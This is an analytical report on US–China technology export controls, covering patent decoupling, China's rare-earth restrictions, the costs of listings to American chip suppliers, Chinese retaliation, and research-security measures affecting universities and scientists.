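Han, Jiang and Mei (2024), in *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling*, studied productivity and profits as well as patents. They used citations between Chinese and American patents to measure how closely the two countries' technologies are connected. Suppose Chinese patents cite American ones 70 percent as often as they cite Chinese ones, and American patents cite Chinese ones 10 percent as often as they cite American ones. The average, 40 percent, measures the two countries' integration, and the gap, 60 points, measures how much more China depends on the United States than the reverse. By these measures, integration grew for most of the period since 2000, while China's dependence peaked in 2009.

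In fields where the United States and China cited each other less, Chinese firms later filed more patents, but their profits, productivity and market value fell. Han, Jiang and Mei (2026), in a summary of *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling*, call this "reinventing the wheel". This finding shows that firms can file more patents while performing worse, but it isn't direct evidence about export controls, since citations between two countries can fall for many other reasons.

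An earlier draft by Han, Jiang and Mei (2022), *Mapping U.S.-China Technology Decoupling, Innovation, and Firm Performance*, also found that China depended more on American technology in a field two years after that field became less integrated. They suggest that Chinese firms working alone fell behind as new technology appeared elsewhere, and then had to import it.

The Entity List affected firms differently depending on their field. Han and colleagues found that firms did worse in the sanctioned fields and in "downstream" fields, which build on patents from the sanctioned ones. Firms in "upstream" fields, whose patents the sanctioned fields use, became more productive and produced better inventions. Cao and colleagues found the same pattern in total patents, but no clear upstream gain in high-tech or international patents. These results and the 2007 study's findings on suppliers suggest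 that a refusal helps the Chinese firms that can offer a replacement, even when it hurts the firm that needs one.

The lead also depends on American firms' research, and Cao and colleagues found no overall change in these firms' patenting in the sanctioned fields. Firms that had worked with Chinese inventors filed about 6 percent fewer patents, but other American firms filed more.

### Recovering old ground

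A firm can file more patents and still fall further behind. Suppose a firm's 100 engineers improve its product as fast as the leader's engineers improve theirs. The firm then loses access to a foreign machine, so it hires 40 more engineers and assigns 60 of the 140 to develop a replacement. If each engineer files as many patents as before, the firm's patents rise by 40 percent. But only 80 engineers are still improving the product, so it improves at 80 percent of its old rate. If the replacement takes five years, the firm ends up a year further behind.

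The refusal could still backfire later. Once the machine works, all 140 engineers can return to the product, which then advances 40 percent faster than the leader's. The firm makes up the lost year in two and a half years, and after that it is closer to the leader than it would have been without the refusal. For the first seven and a half years, though, the lead is longer, while the patent count is 40 percent higher throughout. (This assumes that the firm can afford the extra engineers, that progress depends only on how many it has, and that the new machine is as good as the imported one. The last assumption is often the hardest to meet.)

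The importers in the 2007 study don't fit this story perfectly. Most of their extra patents were in fields unrelated to the controlled goods, so they were not simply copying what they had lost. Their suppliers fit it much better, because the suppliers' extra patents were concentrated in the controlled technologies.

### When China cut off rare earths

China has also restricted exports. In 2010 it mined about 98 percent of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, catalysts and electronics, and that July it cut its export quota for the second half of the year by 72 percent. Prices rose 10-fold to 45-fold. The United States, Japan, the European Union and Canada challenged the limits at the World Trade Organization and won, and China removed its quotas in 2015.

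Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025), in *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, examined how manufacturers in other countries responded. They ranked industries by how much of each metal they needed and how hard it was to replace, then counted patents for using less of the metals or none. One patent came from the Korean firm Daesung Electric, which designed a position sensor without a rare-earth magnet and cited the recent price rise as a reason.

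Outside China, an industry one standard deviation more exposed than average had 7.4 percent more of these patents after the cut. Its exports grew 0.35 percentage points a year faster, and more exposed industries also had faster productivity growth. China's own exposed industries, which still had plenty of rare earths, had no similar gain. The surge in patents ended after 2015, when China lifted the limits, which suggests that the restrictions caused it rather than the growth of electric cars and wind turbines.

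This is better evidence of a backfire than a patent count alone, because exports and productivity rose too. But the evidence comes from comparing more exposed industries with less exposed ones, so it does not show that the restrictions left other countries better off. In the researchers' economic model, new technology offsets almost all of those countries' losses, leaving them still slightly worse off.

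Rare earths were also easier to innovate around than an advanced chipmaking machine. Manufacturers usually need only small amounts of the metals, and many of the affected firms were in Japan, Europe and the United States and had some of the best engineers in their industries. They could redesign a motor to use a different magnet, while a Chinese chipmaker without an EUV machine has to recreate decades of other firms' work or find a slower way around it. Even then, manufacturers still depended on China, which dominated rare-earth processing when it again restricted exports, this time of six rare earths and of magnets, in April 2025.

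### What would show real catching up

The most direct evidence that refusal speeds up innovation would be a shorter delay between the leader's product and an equivalent from the target country. SMIC's lag of about five years in transistor density is one such delay, but it would have to shrink over time, and faster than the lags in unrestricted technologies of similar difficulty. Otherwise the target may be developing no faster than it would have without the refusal. The Chinese supercomputer chip, for example, was well under way before the 2015 refusal.

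Sales are also evidence of technical progress if customers have a choice. A Chinese machine that sells only because factories can't get the foreign one may still be years behind. If it also sells in countries where both are available, it has probably caught up on quality or price. Productivity is another useful check because it reflects the extra workers and materials that a worse substitute needs. The rare-earth study has evidence on exports and productivity, while the 2007 study has neither and finds a small fall in sales.

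A government can also test whether refusal has helped to create a real competitor by lifting the control and seeing whether buyers stay with the domestic product. If they go back to the import, the substitute was good enough only while they had nothing better. By that test, Huawei's AI chips had not caught up by the autumn of 2026, when Chinese firms were still paying steep prices for Nvidia's H200, which was announced in 2023.

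## What the controls cost exporting firms

When BIS lists a Chinese firm, the firm's American suppliers lose some or all of its business, often within days. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024, revised February 2025), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper, examines what happened to American companies that were selling to Chinese firms when BIS added those firms to the Entity List or one of two smaller lists. The smaller lists are for military buyers and for firms whose use of American goods BIS could not check.

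### How the share prices reacted

The researchers first estimated what investors thought a listing would cost each supplier. Share prices move for many reasons, so they compared each supplier's actual return with the return it would normally have had:

*abnormal return = actual return − expected return*

The researchers estimated each supplier's expected return from its share prices between 150 and 50 days before the announcement. They measured how closely the shares followed the whole market, and how they moved when small companies did better than large ones or cheap shares did better than expensive ones. If a supplier's shares usually move 1.2 times as much as the market, and the market falls by 1 percent after a listing, the expected return is −1.2 percent. If the shares fall by 3.7 percent instead, the abnormal return is −2.5 percent.

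Across 250 cases between 2010 and 2022, the average supplier lost $857 million in market value in the 20 days after an export control announcement. The 156 suppliers together lost about $130 billion.

The total is a rough estimate. In a quarter of the cases, the supplier's shares did at least 2.4 percent better than expected. In a slightly different version of the estimate, the 95 percent range for the average fall was 1.5 to 3.8 percent, which would put the total between about $80 billion and $200 billion. The calculation also seems to apply one average percentage to companies of very different sizes. If the largest suppliers' shares fell by a smaller percentage than those of small suppliers, the true total is lower.

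Share prices have an advantage over the satellite industry's surveys of lost sales, because a company can't exaggerate its share price to get looser rules. But a price reflects the profits investors expect over many years, so the $130 billion is a one-off loss of value, not an annual cost. The figure leaves out private companies, foreign suppliers, any loss investors had already expected, and any damage to the market as a whole, since the method subtracts the market's movement.

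Investors can be wrong, too. An index of 30 chip companies fell 8 percent after the October 2022 rules and later recovered, according to CSIS's *Collateral Damage*. (That article also attributes the $130 billion to the 2022 rules, but the figure comes from 12 years of listings.)

### The customers that BIS had not listed

Crosignani and colleagues then looked at the suppliers' accounts and customers for three years after a listing. They compared the suppliers with companies of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China but had no listed customers.

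| Measure | Change after a customer's listing |
|---|---|
| Revenue | −8.6% |
| Employees | −6.6% |
| Operating profit | Down by a quarter of its average |
| Capital spending | No significant change |
| Total number of customers | −13% |
| American customers | No significant change |
| Unlisted Chinese customers dropped per year | +50% to +75% |
| New Chinese customers per year | −38% to −41% |

(For new Chinese customers, the study gives a fall of 60 to 68 percent, but this seems to be a slip in converting its coefficients, which imply the smaller figures in the table.)

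The suppliers found no replacement customers in the United States or in allied countries. Banks also gave them smaller term loans and charged them more. These results may slightly overstate the harm, because the researchers left out 17 cases in which a customer's first listing was not the one that hurt the supplier's shares most. They report that including those cases gives similar but less precise results.

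Exporters had reason to drop unlisted customers even though selling to them was still legal. An unlisted firm might pass the goods to a listed one, and the American exporter could be liable. If a supplier earns a 20 percent margin on a sale and risks a fine of twice the sale's value, the ratio in the Applied Materials case, the sale loses money on average once the chance of a fine is above 10 percent. Investigating the buyer would reduce the risk, but for a small order the investigation may cost more than the profit. The buyer might also be listed next, and the supplier would then lose a relationship it had spent years building.

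The suppliers dropped fewer existing customers than the percentages suggest. The average supplier parted with an unlisted Chinese customer only about once every two years, so the increase amounts to perhaps one extra customer dropped every three or four years. The fall in new customers probably did more damage, since these suppliers had been gaining more than one Chinese customer a year.

A 13 percent fall in customers is also too large to come from Chinese buyers alone, since they made up only 9.4 percent of the average affected supplier's customers and most of them stayed. The suppliers may have lost some business outside China as well, though the estimate is imprecise and the true fall could be close to zero.

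*CTRL+EXP+DEL* (Basker and Kamal, 2026), a Census Bureau paper, examines American companies affected by the 2014 controls on exports to Russia. These companies became less likely to sell the controlled goods to Russia, as intended, but they also exported less of other products and less to other countries, and their average payroll fell. A company that loses one market may give up an export department or production line that also served other markets.

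A control that is narrow on paper can restrict more trade in practice. The case for strict controls on a few technologies, a "small yard with a high fence", was that most exporters would lose nothing, but some of them avoided sales that the controls still allowed.

The losses may not last. *Food Fight* (Basker and Kamal, 2025) finds that when Russia banned American food in 2014, the exporters that depended most on Russia were less likely to survive, and the survivors lost a lot of revenue but recovered within five years. The New York Fed study covers only three years, so it could miss a similar recovery. But a component designed for one Chinese manufacturer is harder to sell to someone else than frozen chicken, so the firms that make such components may recover more slowly.

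### Research at 30 chip companies

Lower profits shorten the technology lead only if companies then do less research, or do it less well. The New York Fed study does not measure research spending. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* does, for the 30 companies in a leading index of chip stocks in September 2024. Andreas Schumacher used the companies' statements to investors to judge which ones the controls had affected, and compared the two years before each control with the two years after it.

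| | Affected companies | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| R&D after the 2019 Huawei listing | About +30% | About +30% |
| Patent filings after the 2019 Huawei listing | +21% | +12% |
| R&D after the October 2022 rules | +68% | +27% |

Schumacher found no substantial evidence that the controls had harmed innovation. He could not test patents after the 2022 rules, because patent offices publish applications only after 18 months.

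The 68 percent figure is weak evidence that the 2022 rules were harmless. The rules restricted the chips and machines behind the AI boom, so the companies they affected were also the ones the boom helped most. If those companies would have raised R&D by 80 percent without the rules, then the rules reduced that growth by 12 percentage points, and the table would still show 68 percent. New subsidies for chipmakers began at about the same time, which makes the effect of the rules even harder to isolate. A 2024 index also leaves out any company that had shrunk too much to qualify.

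The 2019 comparison is more informative because it ended before the boom began. Research grew equally fast in both groups, although the affected companies had just lost business with one of their biggest customers. This was a fairly mild test, though, because suppliers could still sell some products to Huawei under licences or from factories abroad.

The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to. Crosignani and colleagues found that suppliers cut jobs but not capital spending, and Schumacher found that large chip companies protected their research. Companies that expect a long technological race would probably cut the spending that matters least to their next product. Smaller suppliers may not have that choice, and an index of the 30 largest companies doesn't cover them.

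### Nvidia and the toolmakers

Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter to October 2026, up 103 percent from a year earlier. Licensed AI-chip sales to China were $2.4 billion, about 2 percent of the total. For the following quarter, Nvidia forecast revenue of $130 billion, plus or minus 3 percent, and assumed no data-centre chip sales to China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The forecast's margin of error, $3.9 billion, is larger than the October quarter's licensed AI-chip sales to China.

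China may still have been a valuable market for Nvidia. Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips there, which would bring in $85 billion at $25,000 each. But they could hardly have made that many extra chips, and Beijing was letting in very few.

If Nvidia can make only a fixed number of chips and other customers want all of them, it can sell a chip refused to a Chinese buyer to somebody else at about the same price and lose almost nothing. The AI boom has therefore not only hidden the cost of the controls from researchers but also removed much of it, at least for now. Chips designed for China, such as the H20, are an exception because few other customers want them. If demand elsewhere weakens, the loss of Chinese customers will start to reduce Nvidia's sales, and by then many of those customers may have switched to Huawei.

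In 2022 the United States exported $6.4 billion worth of chipmaking equipment to China, and a year later the figure was down to $5.9 billion, according to data quoted in *Collateral Damage*. The Congressional Research Service puts the 2024 figure at $4.2 billion. But the three largest American toolmakers also have factories abroad, and their total sales to China that year were roughly $13 billion, about three times the export figure. Their shareholders therefore lost much less than the trade figures suggest.

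Some of those sales were also made early because Chinese factories were stockpiling, so the toolmakers' accounts looked healthiest just when they were about to lose customers. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* warns of long-term damage to these companies' research, and China was the largest customer for many of them. A new ban on machines for older chips would hurt the toolmakers much more than a limit on the H200 hurts Nvidia, because they don't have nearly as many other buyers waiting.

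### From lost sales to lost research

*Decoupling Risks*, a model by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, estimates what the American chip industry would lose if it had to leave China altogether. American companies supplied $76.7 billion, or 50.7 percent, of the $151.3 billion in chips that Chinese customers bought in 2024. The industry spends 17.7 percent of its revenue on R&D. At that rate, losing all its Chinese sales would cut R&D spending by $13.6 billion in the first year, out of a total of $56.2 billion.

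ITIF also models three partial breaks, including one that represents the Entity List. In the table, the last column adds a calculation of how much later the industry would finish work that should take five years, if progress is proportional to spending:

*delay = 5 years ÷ (1 − share of R&D lost) − 5 years*

| Scenario | Chinese sales lost | Lost sales | Lost R&D | Share of R&D lost | Delay to five years' work |
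|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | 10% | $7.7 billion | $1.4 billion | 2.4% | 1.5 months |
| Partial break | 25% | $19.2 billion | $3.4 billion | 6% | 4 months |
| Larger break | 50% | $38.4 billion | $6.8 billion | 12% | 8 months |
| Complete break | 100% | $76.7 billion | $13.6 billion | 24% | 19 months |

On these figures, narrow controls shorten the lead very little, while a complete break shortens it a lot. A control that delayed China by even a few months would make up for the 1.5 months in the top row. The delay to AI developers would probably be even shorter, because they also make progress through better software.

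But the 10 percent in the top row is an assumption. ITIF did not measure how much American companies had lost to the Entity List, so its model can't show whether listings cost them a little or a lot. ITIF also assumes that companies cut research in line with revenue, which the 30 chip companies did not do. And it assumes that foreign competitors replace every lost American sale, and therefore that the United States does not use the foreign direct product rule to stop them, although BIS uses that rule a great deal.

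The model also leaves out the downward spiral that *Collateral Damage* describes, in which lower sales lead to less research, then to worse products and still lower sales. ITIF warns of something similar in its report, but in its calculations lost research never reduces later sales. In the model, the American share of the world market is 38 percent five years after a complete break and recovers to 40 percent after ten, compared with 48 percent without a break. If the spiral is real, the model underestimates the long-run cost.

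ITIF concludes that the government should keep chip controls to a minimum. ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists Nvidia, Intel, Qualcomm, Texas Instruments, the Semiconductor Industry Association and the AI developer Anthropic among those that gave it more than $10,000 in the past year. Most of these donors would gain from looser rules, so ITIF's assumptions are worth checking. ITIF publishes them, and the arithmetic is simple enough for anyone to redo with different ones.

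Who gets the lost sales also matters. In ITIF's scenario of a complete break, Chinese chipmakers gain only $9.1 billion of the $76.7 billion in lost sales, while South Korean companies gain $20.6 billion. The model divides these sales according to each country's existing market share. Crosignani and colleagues found a stronger shift towards China. Listed firms formed about 50 to 60 percent more new relationships with Chinese suppliers, and their total number of suppliers did not fall. Revenue rose by 14 to 17 percent at companies in allied countries that already supplied the listed firms, which fits the jump in equipment exports that Bonnet and colleagues found.

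When a sale moves from a California company to a Dutch one, the American company loses revenue but China's own chip industry gains little. If the sale goes to a Chinese supplier instead, the lost revenue also funds a rival's research.

In *Back & Forth 5*, a debate published by CSIS, Macchiavelli argues from a study he co-wrote that export controls are "clearly a self-inflicted wound" if Washington wants to keep its leverage over China. Navin Girishankar and Matt Borman accept that controls reduce sales, but reply that he should measure the companies' position relative to foreign competitors, which is why they say the allies have to apply the same controls. They are right that a fall in profits is not, by itself, much evidence about the technology lead. But the evidence from suppliers supports Macchiavelli on one point, because for most of the period the allies were not applying the same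 controls, and their companies took some of the business.

### Chinese retaliation

China has responded with restrictions. In May 2023 it barred operators of important infrastructure from buying chips from Micron, the American memory maker, saying the company's products had failed a security review. Micron later decided to stop supplying server chips to China. The ban can't have contributed much to the 49 percent fall in Micron's revenue that fiscal year, though *Collateral Damage* says it probably contributed. The fiscal year ended about three months after the ban, and memory prices had collapsed worldwide.

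In July 2023 China announced that it would require export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, and it added graphite in October. China produced about 90 percent of the world's gallium and 60 percent of its germanium. In August 2023, Intel gave up its $5.4 billion purchase of the Israeli chipmaker Tower Semiconductor after waiting more than 18 months for Chinese approval.

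At first this did limited damage. CEPA's *US China Tech Controls Face Problematic Diagnosis* reports that Beijing was approving licences for the metals and that Chinese officials were celebrating a new Micron plant in Xi'an despite the ban.

China's limits on rare earths and magnets in April 2025 were more serious, because manufacturers of cars, motors and weapons all need them. According to *Export Controls Beyond Security*, Washington suspended its rule on the affiliates of listed firms under pressure from China's control of rare earths. Girishankar and Borman likewise link the Trump administration's reversal on chip restrictions in 2025 to China's easing of its rare-earth limits. Retaliation therefore also weakened American controls, an effect that does not appear in any company's accounts.

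Studies of exporters miss most of the cost of retaliation. A carmaker that stops a production line for lack of magnets may never have sold anything to a listed Chinese firm, in which case these studies don't count it as an affected supplier. It could even be in the comparison group. Retaliation would then worsen that group's results and make the harm to affected suppliers look smaller than it was.

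It is unclear how much of the cost is due to export controls. China announced the April 2025 limits days after President Trump announced large new tariffs, and it might have restricted rare earths in the trade war even if Washington had never restricted chip exports. China's 2023 measures are easier to link to the chip controls, but they were much milder.

China may have more to withhold in future. Trivium China's *China is rethinking its industrial technology export controls* describes a pilot project in which Chinese researchers identified 63 technologies where China leads the world or is competing for the lead, and sorted them by how soon Beijing might restrict their export. The pilot was incomplete and doesn't commit the government to anything. The researchers' method includes estimating beforehand what each control would cost the country imposing it, a step American policy has often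 lacked.

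## Research security and its cost to universities

Export controls cover know-how as well as goods, so they affect American universities, where Chinese students and visitors work in laboratories and professors write papers with colleagues in China. Research security means using disclosure rules, vetting and limits on collaboration to guard such work against theft and unwanted transfer.

### Why most university research is exempt

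In the early 1980s, US officials worried that the Soviet Union was acquiring military technology from American campuses. The National Academies asked a panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, to investigate. The panel reported in 1982 that a great deal of American technology had reached the Soviet Union, but very little of it through universities or open scientific exchange.

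The Corson panel wanted almost all university research to stay open. It would have allowed limits on unclassified work only under four conditions:

- The technology was developing quickly, with little time between basic science and its use.
- It had direct military uses, or it had both civilian and military uses and involved production techniques.
- The Soviet Union would gain a significant military benefit soon.
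- The United States was the only source, or the other sources guarded the information equally well.

The last condition is a test of foreign availability, applied to ideas instead of goods.

In a 1985 directive, President Reagan made it official policy to leave the results of fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible. The directive defined fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. If the government needed to keep some of this research secret, it should classify it. The export rules contain a matching exemption, which a project can lose if the university lets a sponsor block publication.

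### Deemed exports

The exemption covers what researchers discover, but not everything they use to discover it. If a laboratory in the United States reveals controlled technology or source code to a foreign national, the rules treat the disclosure as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". This rule does not apply to permanent residents.

Suppose a Chinese doctoral student in California studies how to etch silicon. She can read any published paper, publish her own results and discuss them with colleagues in China. But if a toolmaker gives her laboratory confidential designs for a controlled machine, the university may need a licence before it shows them to her. It may also need a licence to ship a sample or an instrument to China, because the exemption does not cover physical goods.

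Professors have gone to prison for violating export controls. John Reece Roth of the University of Tennessee let a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student work on an Air Force project to control drones with plasma. A jury convicted him in 2008 under the stricter arms-export rules, and he received a four-year sentence.

### From sales lists to research bans

Beihang University and Northwestern Polytechnical University have been on the Entity List since 2001, according to *多所中国高校被封杀，将禁止几乎所有科研合作！美国再出新规* (2026), an article from the Chinese medical website 丁香园. Sichuan University and several military medical universities are also on US lists. Tsinghua, Peking and Fudan universities are not, at least under their own names.

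A listing can disrupt a university's daily work. After BIS listed the Harbin Institute of Technology in 2020, its students lost access to MATLAB, American software that engineers use for calculations and simulations. But the Entity List doesn't forbid joint papers, because published fundamental research is outside the export rules. *正听丨NSF涉华实体禁令严重损害中美科技合作* (胡, 2026), a commentary in a Chinese state newspaper, uses this point to attack American policy, and its account of the law is correct. UCSF, a medical university in San Francisco, tells its researchers that the US lists rest on different laws, but research funders may use them to add their own restrictions.

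In July 2026 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which provides about a quarter of federal money for basic research at universities, announced that its grants would no longer pay for research with institutions on the lists, or with their employees. NSF's *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities* also bars the lead researchers on a grant from holding a post at a listed institution or taking research money from one. Until then, NSF had weighed the risks case by case, according to Quaggin (2026), in *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*. NSF plans to apply the ban during the fiscal year beginning 1 October 2026, when its new grant guidance takes effect.

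The journal *Science* reported that the ban would cover nearly all Chinese research institutions, according to an extract in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists*. That seems too strong, since some leading universities are not listed. A proposal from the White House budget office would go further and bar work with any institution in a "country of concern". *美国科研新规损人不利己，几乎要全面禁止与中国科学家合作* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网, gives the example of Omar Yaghi, a 2025 Nobel laureate in chemistry whom Tsinghua recruited from Berkeley. American scientists with NSF grants could still work with him under NSF's ban, but not under the budget office's rule. McLean's *Proposed OMB rule would upend scientific research, experts say* (2026) reported that this rule was still a proposal on 7 December 2026.

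Universities already have to check their researchers' foreign ties. Applicants for federal grants must disclose foreign posts and funding. Since 2 December 2025, NSF has required new certifications with each proposal (NSF, 2025). It also requires security training and bars people in "malign" foreign talent programmes (Northern Illinois University, *NSF Policy & System Update*). China's best-known programme of this kind, the Thousand Talents Plan, often let recruits keep their American jobs while working in China, according to Axios' *China talent program increased young scientists' productivity, study says* (2023).

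Since 2020 the State Department has refused visas to Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that it thinks help the Chinese military acquire technology. It revoked more than 1,000 visas in the first few months. In 2025 the Trump administration also used Chinese students' visas as leverage in trade talks, according to the Californian broadcaster KEYT. This makes it harder to tell which visa decisions are about security.

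Canada has a narrower rule than NSF's planned ban. Since 2024, its federal research funders have refused a grant only if the project would advance a listed sensitive technology and one of the researchers has ties to a listed foreign institution. The list of institutions has about 100 entries, mostly Chinese. Under NSF's ban, an American biologist could not use a grant to study bird migration with a colleague at Sichuan University. Canada's rule would not stop a similar project, because bird migration isn't a sensitive technology.

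American universities may avoid more collaborations than the ban covers. NSF had not settled whether a joint paper or a conversation at a conference would count as collaboration. The law firm Steptoe's *New NSF Policy on Collaborations With Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks* warns that a false certification could expose a university to a claim under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses. The University of Kentucky received $37.3 million from NSF in fiscal 2026, according to its *Forthcoming NSF Research Security Policy on Collaborations with Restricted Entities*. With that much money at risk, a university has good reason to turn down a lawful partnership, just as American exporters dropped Chinese customers that BIS had not listed.

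### The China Initiative

The US Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to prosecute economic espionage, but it charged many academics with hiding Chinese jobs or income from their funders. An investigation by MIT Technology Review, cited by The Wire China, found that prosecutors had indicted about 20 academics in the United States within three years and had charged only one with stealing secrets. It also found that 88 percent of all the people charged, in universities and elsewhere, were of Chinese heritage.

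By late 2021, 9 of 24 such cases against academics and government scientists had ended in acquittal or dismissal, according to *Watch Out for Unexplained Changes in the DOJ Online Report* by APA Justice, a group that campaigns against the profiling of Asian Americans. The group also reports that the Justice Department removed failed cases from its online list, which made its record look better.

The best-known conviction was of Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist who lied about his part in the Thousand Talents Plan and his income from a university in Wuhan. He served two days in prison and six months of house arrest. In 2025 he took a post at Tsinghua's graduate school in Shenzhen, so he now spends more time working for Chinese institutions than he did before the prosecution. The Justice Department dropped its case against Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT. An appeals court cleared Feng Tao, a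 chemist at the University of Kansas, in 2024. According to the human rights group Freedom House, he had borrowed hundreds of thousands of dollars from relatives and church members for his defence.

The Justice Department ended the China Initiative in February 2022 and set a higher standard for prosecuting professors (PBS's *U.S. drops name of Trump's China Initiative after criticism*). In 2025, some members of Congress called for the initiative's return.

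The initiative was aimed at espionage but mostly uncovered paperwork offences, so it is poor evidence that universities were a major source of stolen technology. Its failed prosecutions don't mean there was no wrongdoing. Theft of know-how is hard to prove, and a professor who hides a second salary may be deceiving a funder even if no secrets leave the laboratory.

### What happened to the scientists' work

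The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, began its own investigations in August 2018. By July 2021 they had involved at least 214 scientists at 93 institutions, and about 90 percent of the cases concerned China. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) studied how the pressure affected American life scientists who had worked with colleagues in China, including the great majority who faced no accusation. *Scientific Isolation?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025) studied Chinese researchers who had relied on American co-authors. Both papers used difference-in-differences.

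| | American scientists (Jia) | Chinese researchers (Aghion) |
|---|---|---|
| Affected group | 35,140 life scientists with co-authors in China | 23,662 who relied heavily on American co-authors |
| Comparison group | 78,086 with foreign co-authors, but none in China | 17,858 who relied heavily on European co-authors |
| Data | 2015–2021 | 2013–2021 |
| Number of papers | −2.1% | Small fall |
| Citations of their papers | −10.1% | −6% |

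The American scientists with co-authors in China made up 31 percent of the sample but received about 60 percent of its citations. Jia and colleagues also ran an analysis that gave more weight to highly cited scientists, and in it the group's citations fell by about 8 percent. That would be roughly 5 percent of the whole sample's citations.

Citations can fall for reasons other than worse research. Aghion and colleagues cite evidence that Chinese authors began to cite American papers less in these years, which might affect scientists with Chinese contacts the most. But Jia and colleagues got similar results when they used journal rankings, which don't depend on a paper's later citations. Covid could also have hurt work with China more than work with other countries, but it can't explain the start of the decline, which was already visible in 2019.

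The losses were larger in fields that depended more on NIH money and had more joint work with China. Among the affected scientists, those of Asian descent lost more of their NIH-funded output. Several of the 12 scientists interviewed said they had become reluctant to start new projects with China and had lost time changing topics. Projects that nobody started before 2021 would hardly show up in these data, so the long-run loss may be larger.

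The Chinese researchers found new co-authors elsewhere, but these were less accomplished on average. They published about 9 percent fewer papers in the most-cited 5 percent of journals. The most productive researchers lost the most, especially in fields where American science leads.

Aghion and colleagues also made a rough estimate for China as a whole. They think Chinese researchers would have published about 72,000 papers in top journals in 2021 without the American measures, instead of 60,000. That is a fall of 17 percent, compared with only about 4 percent for all Chinese papers. The estimate for top journals assumes that losing an American co-author hurts other Chinese researchers as much as it hurt those in the sample, who had depended on Americans more than most. China's output of top papers still kept growing.

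It is unclear whether this widened the American lead. Aghion and colleagues think that China lost more in total, because 146,000 Chinese researchers had American co-authors in 2018, while 99,000 American researchers had Chinese ones. That is some evidence for the restrictions, if the aim was to slow Chinese science. But the two studies don't measure losses in a way that lets us subtract one country's from the other's. One covers only the life sciences, and neither follows the research through to a product or a weapon. The China Initiative also worked by frightening people away from joint work on all kinds of subjects, most of them unrelated to a technology lead, rather than by withholding technology.

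### What the scientists said

A 2021 survey of 1,949 researchers at leading American universities found that 16 percent of those who had recently done research involving China had ended or suspended a collaboration early. The most common reason was wanting to distance themselves from Chinese collaborators because of the China Initiative, given by 61 percent. About half the scientists of Chinese descent in the survey felt considerable fear or anxiety that the US government was watching them, compared with 12 percent of other scientists.

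*Caught in the crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports on a survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities. Seventy-two percent said they did not feel safe as academic researchers, 61 percent had thought about leaving the country, and 45 percent of those who had won federal grants now wanted to avoid applying for them. Worried scientists were probably more likely to answer, so these shares may be higher than in the whole group, and many who had thought about leaving may never do so. Still, Jia and colleagues found some evidence that scientists with Chinese co-authors became more likely to move abroad after 2018.

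### If knowledge stopped at the border

*Global Science Sustains U.S. Innovation* (Esposito, 2026) examines what the United States might lose if foreign science became less accessible. It traces citations from each of 360,419 papers that NSF helped fund to the nearest patent. A typical path had three steps and took about eight years. American scientists wrote 83 percent of the papers at the start of these paths and American inventors produced 62 percent of the patents at the end, but foreign scientists wrote 56 percent of the papers in between.

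Esposito then deleted citations that crossed the US border, at random, and looked for the shortest path that remained. If paper A leads to an American patent only through a German paper, for example, deleting that link forces the path to take a longer route or ends it. He measured American innovation productivity as:

*productivity = paths ending in American patents ÷ American papers along those paths*

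| Cross-border citations deleted | Paths ending in American patents | Paths ending in foreign patents | American productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Slight rise | Fall | Small fall |
| 50% | −11% | −7% | −9% |
| 100% | −16% | −64% | −50% |

In 11 fields that Congress considers critical, including AI and semiconductors, deleting every cross-border citation reduced productivity by 48 percent overall but reduced the number of paths to American patents by only 20 percent.

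Much of the fall in productivity follows from how productivity is defined. Suppose 100 papers connect a set of discoveries to American patents, and Americans wrote 55 of them. If Americans had to write all 100, productivity would fall by 45 percent even if every patent survived. This would be a real cost, because the United States now gets the other 45 papers without paying for the research, but the country would not necessarily produce half as many inventions.

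Complete closure is also far more extreme than any policy under discussion. It would stop American scientists from using any foreign paper, even one from Germany or Japan, and foreign scientists from using any American one. NSF's ban would stop some joint projects but leave everyone free to read and cite the results. The ban is probably much closer to the 10 percent case, in which slightly more paths ended in American patents because fewer led abroad. But nobody has worked out which percentage would match the ban, and the model doesn't count students who never come or skills that people learn only by working together.

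Broad restrictions short of closure carry a risk for the United States. In the 50 percent case, it loses a larger share of its paths than the rest of the world does, because paths to American patents cross the border more often.

### What is known of the benefit

Some thefts from research institutions are well documented. Li Chen and Yu Zhou, a married couple who each worked for about ten years at the research institute of a children's hospital in Ohio, stole trade secrets about treating disease with exosomes, tiny particles that cells release. They set up a company in China to sell the technology, pleaded guilty in 2020 and went to prison. Hao Zhang, a professor at Tianjin University in China, stole designs for phone components from two American companies rather than from an American university, and his own university gained from the theft.

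Joint research can also help the Chinese military without anyone breaking the law. Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science*, an earlier version of their study, cite work by Stoff and Tiffert, who found papers that American institutions had written with Chinese partners linked to the military. Some of the partners were on the Entity List. The papers are public, so the harm would come mainly from what people learned while doing the research, such as how to run an experiment that others can't get to work. Counting papers doesn't measure how much people learned this way.

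None of these cases or studies shows that China reached any technology later because of the China Initiative, a visa refusal or a disclosure rule. Thorp, who edited the *Science* journals, wrote in *The China Initiative must end* (2022) that the initiative had found very little evidence of trade secrets reaching China. Successful thieves may go undetected, and others may have given up for fear of prosecution, so the benefit could be larger than the court records suggest. But studies have measured the harm to science in samples of tens of thousands of researchers, while the evidence for the benefit consists of individual cases.

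### Targeted vetting or openness

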